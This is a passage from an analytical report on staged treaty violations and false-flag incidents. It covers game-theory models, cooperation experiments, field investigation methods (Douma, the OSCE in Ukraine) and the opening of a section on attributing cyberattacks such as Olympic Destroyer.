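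Fabrication also does far less damage under the forgiving rules. At the 5 percent rate, each side loses 13.8 points from one successful fake if the truce ends for good, 3.5 if it is suspended, and less than 1 if a single report is not enough to suspend or end it. A saboteur who wants to keep the truce suspended has to fake a new violation every time it resumes, which gives investigators another chance to expose the fabrication.

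The two governments also have to suspend and resume cooperation together. If the accuser could retaliate for one round while the accused had to keep cooperating, a government could invent a violation, score 5 points instead of 3, return to the truce and do it again.

### When staging pays

To explain why a government would stage an incident, the model needs an audience. Suppose a government has decided to leave an agreement. If it leaves openly, outsiders impose penalties worth L, such as sanctions, lost allies or lost votes. If it stages an incident first, it pays k for the operation and escapes the penalties unless somebody exposes it. Exposure has probability q and costs the government L plus an extra penalty X for the deception. The expected cost of staging is k + q(L + X), so staging is cheaper than leaving openly if

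q < (L − k) / (L + X)

With L = 10, k = 1 and X = 5, the threshold is 9/15, or 0.6. A government that expects a 30 percent chance of exposure faces an expected loss of 5.5 if it stages the incident and 10 if it leaves openly, so it does better by staging. At 80 percent, the expected loss from staging is 13, so it does better by leaving openly.

The threshold depends heavily on L, the penalty for leaving openly. If L is only 2, the threshold falls to about 0.14, and if L is no greater than k, staging is never worthwhile. This fits the nuclear treaties, which governments mostly left by giving notice or citing a compliance dispute. When L is 30, the threshold rises to 0.83. Harsh penalties for leaving an agreement therefore have the side effect of making a good excuse more valuable. Raising X, the extra penalty for deception, lowers the threshold, but slowly. X has to go from 5 to 20 to halve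 the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3.

The 60 percent threshold compares only two ways of leaving, but a government can also stay. Suppose it would gain 8 points from leaving. It would not leave openly, because it would lose 10 points by doing so. But if it used a staged incident as an excuse, with a 30 percent chance of exposure, its expected loss would be only 5.5 points. It would then leave an agreement that it would otherwise have kept. To keep it in the agreement, the probability of exposure has to be at least 7/15, or about 47 percent, somewhat less than the 60 percent needed to make leaving openly the better way to leave.

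Exposure deters staging less when the penalties come late. If they arrive five rounds late, discounting reduces them from 15 to about 8.9, and a party that stages an incident loses less than one that leaves openly, even when exposure is certain. Such delays are common, though Tonkin is an extreme case, since the release of the official history took more than forty years. The relevant q is therefore the probability that the people who impose penalties are convinced early enough for the penalties to hurt.

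The model leaves out several other factors, some of which lower the threshold while others raise it. Outsiders may stay suspicious even if nobody proves anything. If that suspicion takes 3 points from the accuser's payoff, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5. But a successful lie may also bring penalties on the rival, and if the accuser values those at 5 points, the threshold rises to 0.7 instead. Investigators can also wrongly "expose" a genuine complaint, so a heavy penalty for deception may deter honest accusers too. Finally, governments have to estimate q in advance, and officials who like a plan are probably not the best judges of whether it will leak.

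The biggest omission is a government that does not care about the penalties. If L and X are both close to zero, staging an incident wastes k and the threat of exposure has no effect, so the government leaves without an excuse. Russia in February 2022 looks close to this case where foreign opinion is concerned, so the threat of exposure through better monitoring could not have changed its decision. Better monitoring could at most have helped other governments prepare.

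### Who gets the blame

Outsiders in this model either learn the truth or believe the lie. In practice, they usually have a clue of uncertain quality and some idea of who tends to do such things. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study that situation, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to attack a defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It gains from hitting a guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough that its target is guilty.

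The defender can mistakenly detect an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. Because the defender can blame the wrong attacker, each attacker's behavior affects the others'. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more too.

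Baliga and colleagues show that better attribution can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it. Their clearest example has a single possible attacker, North Korea. An alert about traffic from North Korean servers goes off with probability 3/4 if there is an attack and 1/4 if there is not. The United States is willing to retaliate if it thinks an attack is at least as likely as not. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alerts.

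Then American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. An alert with the code is now proof. But an alert without it is weaker evidence than before, because the analysts think they might have found the code if the attack had been real. The United States retaliates after only a third of those alerts, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. Accusers in a treaty dispute may have the same problem. Once outsiders are used to seeing intercepts and satellite photographs, they are less likely to believe a true accusation made without them.

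Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender can't tell who was behind them. In another example, Iran gets better at noticing Israeli attacks but mistakes many of the newly detected ones for Saudi attacks. It stops trusting signals of an attack by either country and never retaliates, so both attack whenever they can. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more of the attacks that are easy to attribute. The result on false alarms is the most useful for a truce, because a more reliable alarm goes off less often by accident and also does more to deter real violators.

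In the article's analysis, the best country for an attacker to imitate is, other things being equal, one that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to mimic. Aggressive countries attract false flags because the defender already suspects them. Ease of identification matters because if a country's own attacks nearly always point to it, a clue pointing there looks convincing. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible suspect after the hack of Sony Pictures.

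In the model, the defender suffers a real attack and wants to know who did it, whereas the governments that staged the attacks at Mainila and Gleiwitz already knew. The model still applies to an ally or neutral state that has to decide whom to believe. To that audience, a country with a long record of violations is the easiest to frame, and a good record gives some protection against false charges. The article's closest example of a self-inflicted attack was an accident. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but it turned out to be a simulated attack by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

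When evidence is weak, a defender that can commit in advance does better by promising to retaliate more often after some signals, which makes every attacker attack less. It may also do better by promising to retaliate less often after especially ambiguous signals. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for a general audience, that answering every cyberattack with force risks hitting the wrong party and starting a far bigger conflict.

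They also show that giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it where it would once have retaliated harshly. This counts against forgiving rules, including the suspension rule, for which the table shows only a small gap between keeping the truce and cheating. A mild response to an unproven violation makes sense, but violations that investigators confirm need a harsher one.

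### Saboteurs on the outside

The models so far treat each country as a single player, but many people who want to end a truce belong to neither negotiating team. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, asked why extremists manage to wreck some peace processes and not others. They argue that such violence is strategic rather than irrational or indiscriminate, and that it exploits uncertainty between the moderates on each side who are trying to reach an agreement. Neither group can be sure that the other means what it promises, and an attack makes that doubt worse.

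Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that its negotiating partner is sincere. The partner is strong, so if it is sincere it will stop most extremist attacks, and the chance of one getting through is 10 percent. If it is insincere it will ignore them, and the chance is 60 percent. After an attack, the government's confidence in its partner's sincerity should fall from 80 to 40 percent. Now suppose the partner is weak and could not stop most attacks even if it tried, so the chance of an attack is 50 percent if it is sincere and 60 percent if it isn't. An attack then lowers the government's confidence only to 77 percent.

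Violence therefore does the most damage to a deal when the partner looks able to prevent it, so a leader who wants to save one may have to admit that he does not control his own side. Iranian officials reportedly did this in July 2026, when they privately blamed an "errant" faction for the attacks on three ships. But in that case, as in others, a guilty government could have made the same claim.

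A peace process can survive an attack. In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, a bomb planted by a republican splinter group that rejected the peace killed 29 people in Omagh. The agreement survived, partly because hardly anyone thought the main republican party had wanted the bombing.

Extremists of this kind usually attack in their own name, or at least don't pretend to be the other side. A third party that staged a violation would exploit the same mistrust and could hide its role. In the truce model, such a saboteur adds to the false alarms. If false alarms occur naturally in 5 percent of rounds and the saboteur succeeds in 15 percent of the rest, the total rate rises to about 19 percent. A strict truce would then last around five rounds instead of twenty, although both governments wanted to keep it.

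### How people play when mistakes happen

Experiments can test whether real people are as unforgiving as the strict rule. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing with the same partner, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer had a 1 in 8 chance of reversing each intended move. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so if a partner seemed to cheat, it could have been an accident.

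The errors changed the moves themselves, not just the reports of them, so a player whose partner "cheated" by accident really lost points. These errors are therefore more like stray shells than invented attacks, although the injured player faces much the same problem in either case.

With the 1 in 8 error rate, cooperation could in theory sustain itself in three of the four payoff treatments. In the last four games of each session, players cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds in those three treatments and 32 percent in the fourth. In the same three treatments, players who had been cooperating continued to do so 63 to 67 percent of the time after their partner's first defection. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the defection was an error.

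Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate while keeping the most generous payoffs. The last four games of each session gave these results:

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

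So people became more lenient when they knew that accidents happened. At the lower error rate, this was enough to keep cooperation as high as it was without errors, but at the higher rate it was not. Leniency also earned more points. Given how the others were playing at the 1 in 8 rate, a player who punished only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points, compared with 24.0 for one who never forgave a first defection and 21.0 for one who always defected. In the treatment where cooperation could not be sustained, the order was reversed and constant defection earned the most.

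Lenient players can be exploited, as in the truce model. If everyone else waits for two defections in a row before retaliating, a player can do better by defecting every other round. But there was no sign that many people tried this. The best exploitative strategy the researchers considered would have earned only 0.2 percent more than the best cooperative one with the most generous payoffs, though about 5 percent more with less generous ones. A government with analysts and a year to think might find that advantage sooner than a student who decides in a second or two.

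The findings seem fairly solid for an experiment of this kind. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, published by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. The attempt succeeded, meaning that they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### False reports

The experiment in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) was closer to unreliable monitoring. The computer did not change the players' moves but misreported each one with a probability of 20 percent. The subjects were 144 students in Konstanz, and the analysis includes 136 of them. They could chat with each new partner for two minutes before a game began, and after every round the game continued with a probability of 80 percent.

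In one treatment, the two reports in each round were independent. Two cooperating players would then see at least one false report of cheating in 36 percent of rounds, so a truce that ended at the first such report would last less than three rounds on average. In theory, players can't sustain cooperation under these conditions, because it would require a continuation probability of 81 percent, slightly higher than the treatment's.

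In the other treatment, the reports were linked. If both players made the same choice, the reports always matched, whether right or wrong. If the players made different choices, each report was drawn separately. Reports that disagreed therefore proved that one player had cheated, and the player who had cooperated knew who it was. A player who cheated alone had a 68 percent chance of being caught by such a disagreement, and two cooperators could never set off this kind of false alarm. The continuation probability needed for cooperation fell to 54 percent.

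More than half of the players worked this out and used it, yet cooperation did not increase. Players who could be certain that their partner had cheated mostly ended cooperation for good, while players in the other treatment, who could never be certain, gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Bao and colleagues conclude that the two effects cancelled out. This suggests that better evidence may not make a real agreement last longer if the parties respond to each proven violation by leaving. Better evidence would still protect an innocent party from a false charge, a benefit the experiment did not measure.

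In the Konstanz experiment, a player's points depended on what the computer reported about the partner, so a cooperating player who saw a false report of cheating also got the low payoff that went with it. This was unrealistic, because when a government invents an attack, the only harm comes from how people respond.

### Does it help to say it was an accident?

An accused government usually denies the charge or says the act was a mistake. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple version of this with 312 people in Nottingham. The computer again reversed 1 move in 8, but in some sessions each player also had to send a message stating the move they had intended, and they were free to lie.

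Most of the messages were honest, although most players lied at least once. The messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 percent when the reward for cooperating was higher, but reduced it from 39 to 28 percent when the reward was lower. Arechar and colleagues suggest that "I meant to cooperate" is believable only if the speaker has something to gain from cooperating, and that otherwise the messages may make players more suspicious.

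In truces too, it seems that explanations can clear up honest mistakes when both parties still want the agreement, but are not much use when one party is using the incident as a pretext. Finland's offer to pull its troops back in 1939 might have calmed a government that wanted the pact to continue, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had already prepared its invasion.

### What the experiments leave out

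The laboratory games have no audience, so they can't measure L, the outside penalty that makes staging worthwhile. Survey experiments can measure part of it by describing an imaginary event to members of the public, randomly varying one detail, such as whether the other side broke the agreement first, and comparing the answers. But respondents are told what happened as fact, while in a real crisis they would hear it from a government that may be lying about it.

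None of the laboratory experiments tested a staged treaty violation, because no player could frame a partner. A direct test would not be hard to design. Two players would keep a truce, and one of them could pay to send a false report about the other to a third player who hands out penalties. The experimenter would vary the chance of exposure. If people behaved as the staging model predicts, false reports would become rare once that chance reached about the calculated threshold.

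Even a clean result would need care before anyone applied it to governments. Students play for a few dollars, know the exact error rate and face a new stranger every few minutes. Governments have long memories, rival agencies and leaders who may lose office or worse, and they don't know exactly how often their sensors are wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Officials, too, plausibly become more patient when they know that false alarms are common, but the Harvard data don't show that they would keep cooperating two times out of three after a missile had landed.

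## Field investigations: which monitoring methods expose a staged incident

Whether outsiders can expose a staged incident in time depends largely on the evidence it leaves, such as craters, noise, chemical residue and witnesses. Whoever fakes an attack has to get all of this right, because investigators may need only one piece of evidence that doesn't fit. Most of the evidence shows what happened and where, but little of it shows who did it.

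### Craters and impact damage

A shell that lands at an angle scatters its fragments unevenly, and the pattern shows roughly which direction it came from. The angle of descent also gives some idea of the distance. At Mainila, a joint inquiry of the kind Finland proposed could probably have measured the craters within a day. When rockets hit the Ukrainian-held city of Mariupol in January 2015, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) examined the craters and reported the same day that the rockets had come from the north-east and east, where separatists held territory.

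The direction a shell came from doesn't show who fired it when the line of fire crosses both sides' territory. In February 1994 a mortar bomb killed more than 60 people at the Markale market in Sarajevo, and the Bosnian Serbs accused the Bosnian government of shelling its own people. UN investigators could estimate the bomb's direction. But a mortar crew can hit the same spot from different distances by changing the propellant charge, so the bomb could have come from either side of the front line. A UN tribunal did not rule until 2003 that the bomb had come from Serb-held territory.

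### Sound, tremors and radar

The Finnish guards at Mainila located the gun by ear, but several microphones can locate one much more accurately. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so if a gun is 680 metres farther from one microphone than from another, the bang reaches the farther microphone two seconds later. That delay places the gun on a curve, and with three or more microphones, the curves from different pairs cross near its position.

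Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, cover larger areas. Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, found more than 1,200 explosions in northern Ukraine between February and November 2022. The worldwide network that detects nuclear tests uses the same technology, but shells and missiles cause much weaker vibrations, so the sensors have to be much closer. Seismic records can show that an alleged attack never took place, or took place at a different time, but they can't distinguish a staged explosion from a genuine one. Dando, Egeland and Schutte (2025), in *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, point out that the sensors can work underground or far from the fighting, which makes them hard to sabotage, and that results can be available almost immediately.

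Radar can show whether an aircraft or missile was where the accuser says it was, but governments own most radars. After Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's Defence Ministry said its radar had detected a Ukrainian military jet nearby. Two years later it released radar data that showed no such jet. A foreign government with its own copy of the data could have pointed this out in the first week.

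### Satellites and drones

Satellite images can show whether launchers or aircraft were in place before an incident, and whether damage blamed on an attack was already there. The main problem is timing, because a satellite passes over only at certain hours, when clouds may block its view. A drone can stay longer, but bad weather or jamming can keep it away. Images can also be synthetic, so investigators need to know who took them and how they were stored.

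### Samples and interviews

Samples of soil, wood or metal can contradict a claim about which substance was used and where it came from. They are useful only with a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample and when. Laboratory work is slow, and the first published results from the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria took three months. Laboratory work can also go wrong, as in the yellow rain affair, when the American government relied mainly on one laboratory.

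Witnesses can contradict the official time or sequence of events, and they sometimes mention things nobody thought to ask about. But someone may have coached them, threatened them or, as in the Korean germ warfare inquiry, chosen them.

### Inspectors who are already there

Resident inspectors need no permission to visit after an incident, because they live at the site. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the thirty Americans who spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty, checking the trucks that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If either government had falsely claimed that banned missiles had left one of these factories, the other could have answered the same day. But resident inspectors can monitor only the site where they live, and these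 inspectors had left long before the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

In a joint commission, officers from both sides visit the scene together. They can agree on basic facts, such as the number of craters, before each government settles on its own version. But either side can wreck the commission by walking out. In 2017, Russian officers left the joint centre that recorded ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine.

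The times in the table are rough and assume that investigators have the sensors or can reach the site.

| Method | What it observes | What it can contradict | Time to an answer | Where it has failed or falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater and impact analysis | Direction, angle and force of impact | Which side fired, or how a weapon arrived | Hours to days | Sarajevo, 1994: the line of fire crossed the front |
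| Microphones and seismometers | Time and place of shots and explosions | That an attack happened, or when | Minutes to hours | A staged explosion looks genuine |
| Radar | Tracks of aircraft and missiles | That an aircraft was present | Minutes, if the owner shares the data | MH17: Russia published conflicting accounts |
| Satellites and drones | Equipment, movements, damage | That damage was new, or a base inactive | Hours to days | Clouds, jamming, hours without coverage |
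| Environmental samples | Chemical residue and materials | Which substance was present, and its source | Weeks to months | Yellow rain: too much weight on one laboratory |
| Interviews | What people saw, heard and suffered | The official time or sequence of events | Days to weeks | Korea, 1952: the hosts supplied the witnesses |
| Resident inspectors | Traffic and activity at one site | That banned goods left the site | Same day | They see nothing elsewhere |
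| Joint commissions | Whatever both sides examine together | Basic facts that one side misstates | Days | Ukraine, 2017: Russia left |

### Douma: a claim of staging, tested

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive against the rebel-held city of Douma near Damascus, a yellow gas cylinder ended up on the roof of a residential building where 43 people died. Another ended up in a second residential building, on a bed in an empty flat, near a hole in the ceiling. Western governments blamed the Syrian government. Syria and Russia said armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western support.

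The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on these weapons, sent a fact-finding mission, which Syria itself had requested. According to a redacted interim report that Bellingcat later published, OPCW (2020), Russia welcomed the request and an advance team left on 12 April. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria on 14 April without waiting for the mission's findings. Gunmen then fired on a UN security team checking the route, and the inspectors did not take their first samples until 21 April, two weeks after the attack. They found signs of tampering at the site, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*.

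When the interim findings came out in July, laboratories had tested 29 of the 129 samples, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). They found possible evidence of chlorine but no nerve agent, although some of Syria's accusers had alleged one. The inspectors also visited two sites where Syria suspected rebels of making chemical weapons and found no indication that they had. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but it had no authority to say who. Russia rejected the report and repeated that the White Helmets had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019).

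In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to set up a team that could name those responsible. Its report on Douma, OPCW (2023), came out nearly five years after the attack. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The team also tested several versions of the claim that the attack was staged, including fake patients, bodies brought from elsewhere, cylinders carried in by hand, and bleach or pesticide spread to imitate a gas attack.

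The chemical evidence for chlorine gas is strong. When the gas reacts with compounds in wood and other materials, it can produce chlorinated phenols. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol, a heavily chlorinated one, near both cylinders but not in the street outside the first building. No published study had shown that bleach could chlorinate phenols that heavily. Some pesticides contain tetrachlorophenol, but only as a minor impurity in pentachlorophenol, which was absent from the samples.

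A laboratory also exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again, to see how much unreacted material was left. The level of one marker rose fivefold in samples that had already absorbed a lot of chlorine and up to a hundredfold in those that had absorbed little. Wood from floor level had absorbed more than wood from two metres up, as expected if the source was a gas two and a half times as heavy as air. To imitate this pattern with bleach, someone would have had to apply different strengths in different places, without knowing where inspectors would take samples.

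Conifer wood from both buildings in Douma contained two compounds that together point to chlorine gas. According to the OPCW's expert, no other single chemical produces both. Scientists learned of this signature only through the Douma investigation, so it is very unlikely that anyone planted it, but nobody had tested it in an earlier case.

An expert simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. The damage at the second building was consistent with a cylinder hitting the roof at 50 to 60 metres per second after falling at least about 140 metres. The only higher building close enough was about 15 metres taller, and a cylinder pushed off it would have landed at about 17 metres per second. Anyone carrying the cylinders up would have had to get almost 300 kilograms through narrow corridors in each building, unnoticed and under heavy shelling.

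Fourteen witnesses said the attack took place between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight records showed no helicopters over Douma from 17:40 to 19:04, then at least five between 19:10 and 19:38. Five had taken off since 19:00 from Dumayr airbase, about eight minutes away. The evidence that they were Syrian is less direct. Russia also flew helicopters of this type in Syria, and the team relied partly on Syria's earlier use of similar cylinders and on the lack of conclusive evidence that anyone else had flown that evening.

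### The dissenting inspectors

Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the fact-finding mission's conclusions. One of them, the engineer Ian Henderson, calculated in an assessment leaked in 2019 that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres would have gone right through the first roof. Since it had not, he thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. The OPCW replied that he had not justified the 500-metre minimum and that his result fitted a lower drop equally well, which seems right.

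Henderson also thought the second cylinder could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The OPCW's experts estimated that the cylinder and its frame were originally 167.5 centimetres long and the hole 166, but that the impact had shortened the frame enough for the cylinder to fit. Henderson could not see how the cylinder had reached the bed, which was not directly under the hole. The OPCW suggested that it had bounced off the floor and turned over in the air. That is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it, and it is the least convincing part of the official account.

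The other inspector, who had worked on the interim report, argued that the laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which might have had an ordinary source. In 2020 an OPCW inquiry concluded that both men had seen only part of the evidence, since much of the work took place after their involvement ended. This may be true, but it does not address their arguments. The tests on the wood do address them, because an ordinary source would be unlikely to leave more chlorine near the floor and close to the cylinders.

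Outside critics also objected to the procedure. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* criticized the OPCW's Executive Council for voting down a briefing by the whole team, and the final report for being anonymous and leaving out evidence that people had staged a video of victims in a hospital. Some secrecy was necessary to protect witnesses, but letting the inspectors argue in front of member states would probably have done the OPCW more good than harm. The hospital video matters less than the critics suggest, because even if everyone in it was acting, 43 people had died in another building.

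The OPCW answered Syria's and Russia's questions in writing in May 2019 (OPCW 2019). By then the investigation had at least narrowed the argument, because Russia no longer disputed that the cylinders might have contained chlorine, only how they had got there.

### The OSCE in Ukraine: counting without blaming

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine from 2016 to 2021. It did not formally say which side was responsible for them because its tasks did not include attribution (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, *Presence without Power*, 2025). The OSCE wrote the mission's mandate in March 2014, before the war in the east began, and never updated it. The later ceasefire agreements did not define a violation or fix the exact line between the two sides.

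The counts were therefore hard to interpret. Interfax-Ukraine's *Security situation in eastern Ukraine deteriorates* reported almost 16,000 violations in one December week, 35 percent more than the week before. This showed that the fighting had got worse, but not who was responsible. Monitors at Donetsk railway station counted 594 explosions in two days, including both incoming and outgoing fire, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE monitors observe some 800 explosions in Donbas over weekend*. That total could not have shown whether one side had staged a single attack that weekend and the other had answered with a hundred shells.

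Monitors could sometimes come close to naming a culprit. At Mariupol they reported the direction the fire came from, and maps showed who held that ground. But separatist forces often blocked access to their territory, destroyed cameras and jammed drones. Cameras still recorded up to a third of the violations in 2020 and 2021.

Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, counts the inability to attribute violations among the mission's main weaknesses. Friedrich and Mackiewicz think attribution could have put some pressure on Russia, though they place more weight on the lack of any penalty for violations. The mission also had good reason to be cautious, because the OSCE works by consensus and Russia could block the extension of its mandate alone. Russia did so in March 2022, and the mission then closed (Wittkowsky 2022, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*). It might have done so years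 earlier if the monitors had regularly blamed its allies. Even without naming violators, the mission helped by arranging local truces so that workers could repair water and power lines near the front.

### The Geneva study

A future ceasefire in Ukraine would be much harder to monitor. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, assumes a front line of more than 1,000 kilometres with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. That is at least 15,000 square kilometres, not counting the areas behind the front where each side would keep its heavy weapons.

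The study proposes several layers of monitoring. Satellites and long-range drones would watch large areas. Tethered balloons and cameras on masts would cover crossings and other important points, while small drones with a range of about five kilometres would fly from patrol vehicles. Seismic and acoustic sensors would detect explosions, and radar and camera buoys would cover the coast. The data would go to a coordination centre that both governments could consult, and outsiders would help check it. Kemp still wants human monitors, partly because people who have lived under drones for years may not trust another one.

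Kemp warns that cheap drones make it easy for either side, or a rogue group, to carry out a false flag attack. Every authorised drone could transmit a constantly changing digital signature that all parties could check against a shared record, and a drone without one would set off an alarm. The alarm would show that the drone was unauthorised, but not who was flying it, so a false flag attack could still succeed. Radio detectors might help to find the pilot, but some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link.

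Kemp acknowledges other limits. No system could watch every kilometre, and bad weather or hilly ground can make cameras useless. The warring sides may shoot at equipment, which does them less political damage than attacking people. They may also suspect monitors of spying, so they would have to agree in detail on what equipment to allow. Someone could tamper with the data to frame the other side. Kemp calls attribution a "tricky issue" and wants agreed procedures for investigating serious incidents, but he does not settle who would make the final decision. The study sets out options, and nobody has tried the whole system in the field.

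### When refusing an inquiry counts as evidence

The Soviet Union refused a joint inquiry at Mainila. A refusal like this suggests guilt only to the extent that an honest government would have agreed. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an accusation is false. If 90 percent of governments with a false story would refuse an inspection, but only 30 percent of honest ones would, a refusal should raise the outsider's suspicion to 75 percent. If the alleged attack hit a secret missile base, perhaps 80 percent of honest governments would refuse too, and a refusal should raise suspicion only to about 53 percent.

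The most common innocent reason for refusing an inspection is to protect secrets. Inspectors at a military base, for instance, might see equipment unrelated to the incident. Fighting is another innocent reason, if it really is nearby. A government may also refuse because the proposed inspection could not answer the question, as with Russia's display of the 9M729 canister in 2019.

Refusing an inspection counts more heavily against an accuser that controls the site and rejects every alternative. Russia, for example, had good reason to keep foreigners out of Putin's residence at Valdai in December 2025, but it could have given the drone debris to a neutral laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, a compromise that lets the host cover sensitive equipment while inspectors look at the rest. A government that rejects even that has a weaker excuse for refusing inspection.

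Syria's conduct after Douma counts against it. Although it was the accused party, it said others had planted the cylinders, so they were potentially its best evidence. In May 2018 it told the OPCW that it was keeping them safe for its own investigation. It never shared the results, and in July 2021 it reported that the cylinders had been lost in an attack on the site where it stored them. It never let the OPCW's attribution team into the country and did not reply to an invitation to present evidence at a place of its choosing. Russia argued that the OPCW had no legal power to create the team. That could explain why the two governments would not cooperate with the team, but not why they never published solid evidence of staging themselves.

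Several sources also told the team that people had threatened witnesses, including medical staff. The team sensibly did not use these reports to decide who had carried out the attack, because local officials may intimidate witnesses without knowing what happened.

### What made exposure easier

The flight records from Douma were valuable because they existed before anyone made an accusation, so nobody could shape them to fit a story. They were also complete that same evening, whereas the chemical work took months or years. Sensors installed after an incident can only help investigate later ones.

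It also helps if more than one party holds the records. Kemp notes that sensors on a government's own side of the line are most likely to detect its opponent's violations, so both sides have a selfish reason to install them. If the data went to both governments and a neutral centre in real time, no one party could later lose or edit the only copy.

Prompt access is harder to secure, even where a treaty requires it. Syria had a legal duty to let OPCW staff in but kept the attribution team out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have not used challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another, against suspects backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual sensor readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A ceasefire agreement could also set a deadline for access and specify what happens if a party misses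 it.

Whether investigators can name a culprit depends on how their organisation takes decisions. The OPCW's members created its attribution team by a majority vote, despite Russia's opposition. In the OSCE, Russia could close the whole mission by itself. The OPCW team still spent two years on Douma before it named Syria. A truce can collapse in hours, so investigators monitoring one would need permission to publish a provisional finding within a few days, say how confident they were, and correct it later if necessary.

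## Digital evidence: forged traces, synthetic images and AI agents

Anyone can easily copy computer code, photographs and log files, so digital evidence is easier to forge than physical evidence such as a crater. But a cyberattack usually passes through machines that belong to several people, and a forger rarely controls the records on all of them.

### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Investigators usually begin with the malicious program. Hacking groups reuse their own code, so a program that shares rare features with one from an earlier attack may come from the same group. Investigators then look at the servers, internet addresses and online accounts that the attackers used. Attackers often rent these under false names, but they sometimes use the same ones twice. A group's working hours or repeated mistakes can also identify it. Investigators also ask who would want to attack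 this particular victim. Governments may have stronger evidence, such as an intercepted conversation, but they rarely publish it.

Code is easier to fake than infrastructure or behaviour, because security companies collect and share samples from past attacks, and anyone with a sample can copy parts of it. Faking the infrastructure would require servers or accounts that the framed group had used. A forger who wanted to fake the behaviour would have to act like that group for weeks without making a mistake.

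Several kinds of evidence are harder to forge than one only if they are independent. Suppose a forger has a 50 percent chance of getting each of four kinds right. If they are independent, his chance of getting all four right is about 6 percent. But if all four come from one copied program, a forger who copies it well gets them all right, so his chance stays near 50 percent.

Genuine attacks also leave clues that don't fit, because attackers buy tools from each other and borrow code. Such a clue therefore doesn't prove forgery.

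### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 a cyberattack hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the time of the opening ceremony. It knocked out display monitors, the wifi and the official website, and people almost immediately blamed groups in North Korea, Russia and China, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky*. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reported that the malware, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, also reached two ski resort hotels and a French company that ran computer services for the Games.

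An analyst in Recorded Future's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer* describes a very small overlap between the Olympic Destroyer malware and earlier programs, then further overlaps with both Chinese and North Korean code. This mixture quickly made the company's lead analyst suspect a false flag. North Korea was a plausible culprit because the Olympics were in South Korea, although its athletes had been invited.

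Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found strong but misleading evidence that pointed to North Korea. One feature of the program completely matched the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to that country, and SecurityWeek reported that the feature appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database.

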